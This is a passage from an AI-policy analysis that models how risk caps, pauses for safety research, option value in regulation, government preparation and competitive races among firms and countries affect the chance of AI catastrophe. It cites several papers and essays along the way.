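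Without any safety research, the final model would cause a catastrophe after about 11 days on average, a rate 57 times the cap. Researchers would have to halve that rate 5.8 times. If safety research is as productive as Gan's central case assumes and gets all the computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months, so all of them take at least 17.2 months. Only 30 months are available, so safety research must be at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as the central case assumes. If the regulator can't rule out a lower value, no rule can guarantee that both promises will be kept.

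This minimum leaves no computing power for developing AI. Gan also finds a rule that works in full. Companies first spend 12 months on safety research alone, without making AI more capable, and then do the development they would have done at full speed. By then they have four times as much computing power, so this development needs an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety research.

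This rule satisfies both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the central value. At exactly 0.69, the risk of catastrophe is 8 per cent. Customers receive no AI services for the whole 30 months, so they lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of services. Gan's results do not settle whether some other rule would satisfy both promises between 0.57 and 0.69.

The main inputs are judgments that the AI Futures Project offered as an example. They include the 18 months, the 75 per cent risk, the three companies and the year of allowed delay. Gan chose the central productivity, which nobody has measured, so that a 12-month pause would lower the risk from 75 to 40 per cent, the group's guess at what good regulation could achieve. With the same cap and productivity, a full-speed risk of 25 per cent would reduce the minimum from 0.57 to about 0.35.

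Gan also assumes that lessons from weak models fully protect stronger ones. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as AI improves, the rule of learning first works only if safety research is more productive than the central value. The best time to pause can also change. In a related calculation with no risk cap, a 12-month pause works best at the start. But if half the early knowledge is lost and safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, the best pause starts after nine months and leaves a 27 per cent risk, compared with 30 per cent for a pause at the start. Bostrom's advice to pause late therefore depends on stronger models being much more informative than weak ones.

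The cap alone does not guarantee a lower total risk. Thirty months at the maximum allowed risk would add up to a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The learning-first rule results in a much lower total because it keeps the risk far below the cap for most of that time. A regulator concerned about total risk could cap it directly.

Some of the safety gain requires no delay. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers moving computing power from customers to safety research without changing the pace of development. Customers would lose 11.5 per cent of the services they would otherwise receive during the 18 months, and the risk would fall from 75 to 51 per cent.

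### Guarantees and wider uncertainty

The cost of a guarantee depends on the lowest productivity that the regulator cannot rule out.

| Lowest possible productivity | Months of safety research first | Five-year services lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 4.1 per cent |
| 0.69 | 12 | 13 per cent |
| Below 0.57 | No rule works | |

Greater uncertainty thus calls for more prevention, until no amount is enough. This follows from the definition of a worst-case guarantee, so it gives the precautionary principle less support than it seems to. Such a guarantee depends only on the bottom of the range, however high the top is, and widening the range lowers the bottom.

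In this example, uncertainty about productivity makes a 12-month pause slightly less valuable to a planner who looks at average risk, even though it makes the guarantee impossible. If productivity is known to equal the central value, the pause lowers the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. If productivity is equally likely to be half or one and a half times that value, and the full-speed risk is 75 per cent in both cases, the pause lowers the average risk to about 42 per cent.

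The analysis so far concerns the spread of possible values today. Learning about productivity has a separate value, because evidence that ruled out anything below the central value would cut the cost from 13 to 4.1 per cent of services. The regulator need not wait for that evidence, because both rules in the table begin with safety research alone. It could start now and decide after seven and a half months whether to continue.

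Fixed shares of computing power produce the same dates however productive safety research is, so the risk varies, while a risk cap lets the dates vary instead. In Gan's simulation of a company that slows down only as the cap requires, the delay is 12 months at the central productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter. A government that fears a rival may be unable to accept delays that long, and would probably abandon the cap just when safety research was going badly.

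### Two claims to option value

Supporters of pacing want to delay AI until people know more about it, and opponents of regulation use the same reasoning to delay the law. In *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) argues that regulators hold a "real option", the finance term for a right to invest later. They can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know where problems arise. Rinehart adds that AI would still be regulated in the meantime, because consumer protection, product recalls and hundreds of federal rules and standards already apply to it.

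Both arguments are valid in form, because a dangerous system that is held back can still be released later, and waiting to pass a law leaves open the chance to write a better one. The same conflict appeared in climate policy, where both emissions and spending to cut them were hard to reverse. Which argument is stronger depends on how much harm each mistake would do and how long the harm would last.

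Suppose AI has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and everyone will know in a year whether it is. A law that costs 1 a year would prevent all the harm. If the law must stay in force for ten years whatever people learn, the government should wait unless dangerous AI would cause expected harm of more than 91 in a year without the law. If the law expires after one year unless legislators renew it, that threshold falls to 10. An expiry date therefore removes most of the option value of delaying regulation in this example.

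Laws without an expiry date are hard to undo. The US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, and companies and agencies adapt to whatever rules exist. Legislators can still repeal a law, but nobody can recall a model that others have already copied, or restore human control after losing it. A temporary restriction, such as a short delay to a release, is the easiest of these mistakes to correct, although people who would have benefited in the meantime do not get that time back.

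Rinehart's argument works best for harms that people can detect and correct, such as discrimination by hiring software. For existential risks, Rinehart considers detection more important than prevention. That can be true only if a warning arrives early enough for the government to respond, and in a fast takeoff it might not.

### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose a middle course in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare to regulate well if it becomes necessary. It takes years to hire experts, set up secure channels for information and write suitable powers into law, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will probably be too late.

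Their proposals include reports from companies to the government, audits, protection for whistleblowers, better security against theft and more money for the agencies that test AI. They consider the burden on companies very small. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

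The proposals would also let agencies update the rules. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model behind its best reasoning system. Legislators would have needed a new bill to change the threshold, whereas an agency could have revised its own much faster.

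Their reasoning also counts against some proposals that seem to favor waiting, such as the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a spending bill in 2025. Supporters of the ban feared a patchwork of burdensome rules. But Congress would have found the ban hard to reverse and was unlikely to pass a federal law in its place, so the ban would have given up the option that Rinehart wants regulators to keep.

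Winter and Bullock go too far when they argue that governments should spend almost unlimited money and effort on these measures. They reason that even a 5 per cent chance of some benefit would justify the cost a thousand times over, but whether it would depends on the size of the benefit. In the earlier project example, preparing a faster response was worth at most 0.45.

Options are also risky when someone else will exercise them. A later government might use emergency powers over AI to punish opponents or entrench itself. Winter and Bullock acknowledge this risk, so they leave broader emergency powers out of their plan.

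They published the essay in April 2026, before AI progress accelerated, and said that preparation would stop being sufficient once transformative AI was imminent. By June, Amodei thought that point was close. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic's earlier proposals had aimed to preserve options, which he no longer thought was enough. If the AI Futures Project's November forecast is right and a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, a government that starts now has time to introduce reporting rules and place evaluators inside companies, but little time to build a new agency. It might then need to slow AI development to finish preparing.

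### Rivals who do not wait

The analysis so far assumes a single planner who can choose to wait. An option game is an economic model that combines option value with competition. In Tan's 2025 option game of the AI race, rivals go ahead even though waiting has value.

The earlier project, which yields 1 immediately and later either 3 or a loss of 4, shows how this can happen. If good evidence is coming, waiting is worth 1.5 to a single planner, while going ahead is worth only 0.5. Now suppose that several rivals want the project and only the first to start collects the gains. Rivals who start together are equally likely to be first, and the loss falls on every rival.

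| Average payoff to each rival | Two rivals | Four rivals |
|---|---|---|
| All wait for the evidence | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Going ahead while the others wait | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All go ahead | −0.75 | −1.38 |
| Staying out while others go ahead | −2 | −2 |

Two rivals who trust each other both wait. With four rivals, each would have only a quarter of the chance of collecting the later gain, so each does better by going ahead even if the others wait. All four go ahead and end up worse off than if they had all waited. A rival who stayed out would do even worse, suffering the same loss with no chance of the gains.

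A greater danger does not always stop the race. If the possible loss is 40 instead of 4, going ahead alone is worth −17.5, so no company wants to start first. But a company that expects a rival to start still does better by joining, because it faces the possible loss either way. When the danger is this large, companies mainly need proof that their rivals are waiting, which evaluators inside each company could provide. When the danger looks small enough to risk, they also need penalties.

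In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study a different choice, in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first but leaves less for making it safe. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put more into speed, and the risk of doom if AGI arrives rises. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below that critical size.

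These models weaken Sacks's suggestion that companies simply slow down by themselves. A company that slows down gives up its chance at the gains but removes only its own part of the danger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor can each help in some circumstances.

The same problem arises between countries. Gan represents the rival country by the 12-month limit on delay, without modeling its choices. That figure comes from the AI Futures Project, which estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models. If the true limit is six months, safety research must be at least 0.72 times as productive as the central assumption for both promises to be possible.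 If an agreement with China allowed ten years of delay, the minimum would fall to about 0.12.

An agreement could therefore make a guarantee possible even when safety research is slow. IFP recommends that the United States use its existing talks with China to prepare ways of checking compliance, so that an agreement remains possible. The AI Futures Project warns that if an agreement broke down, the computing power that countries had left unused could produce a very fast takeoff, with less time to respond than if they had never agreed to slow down.
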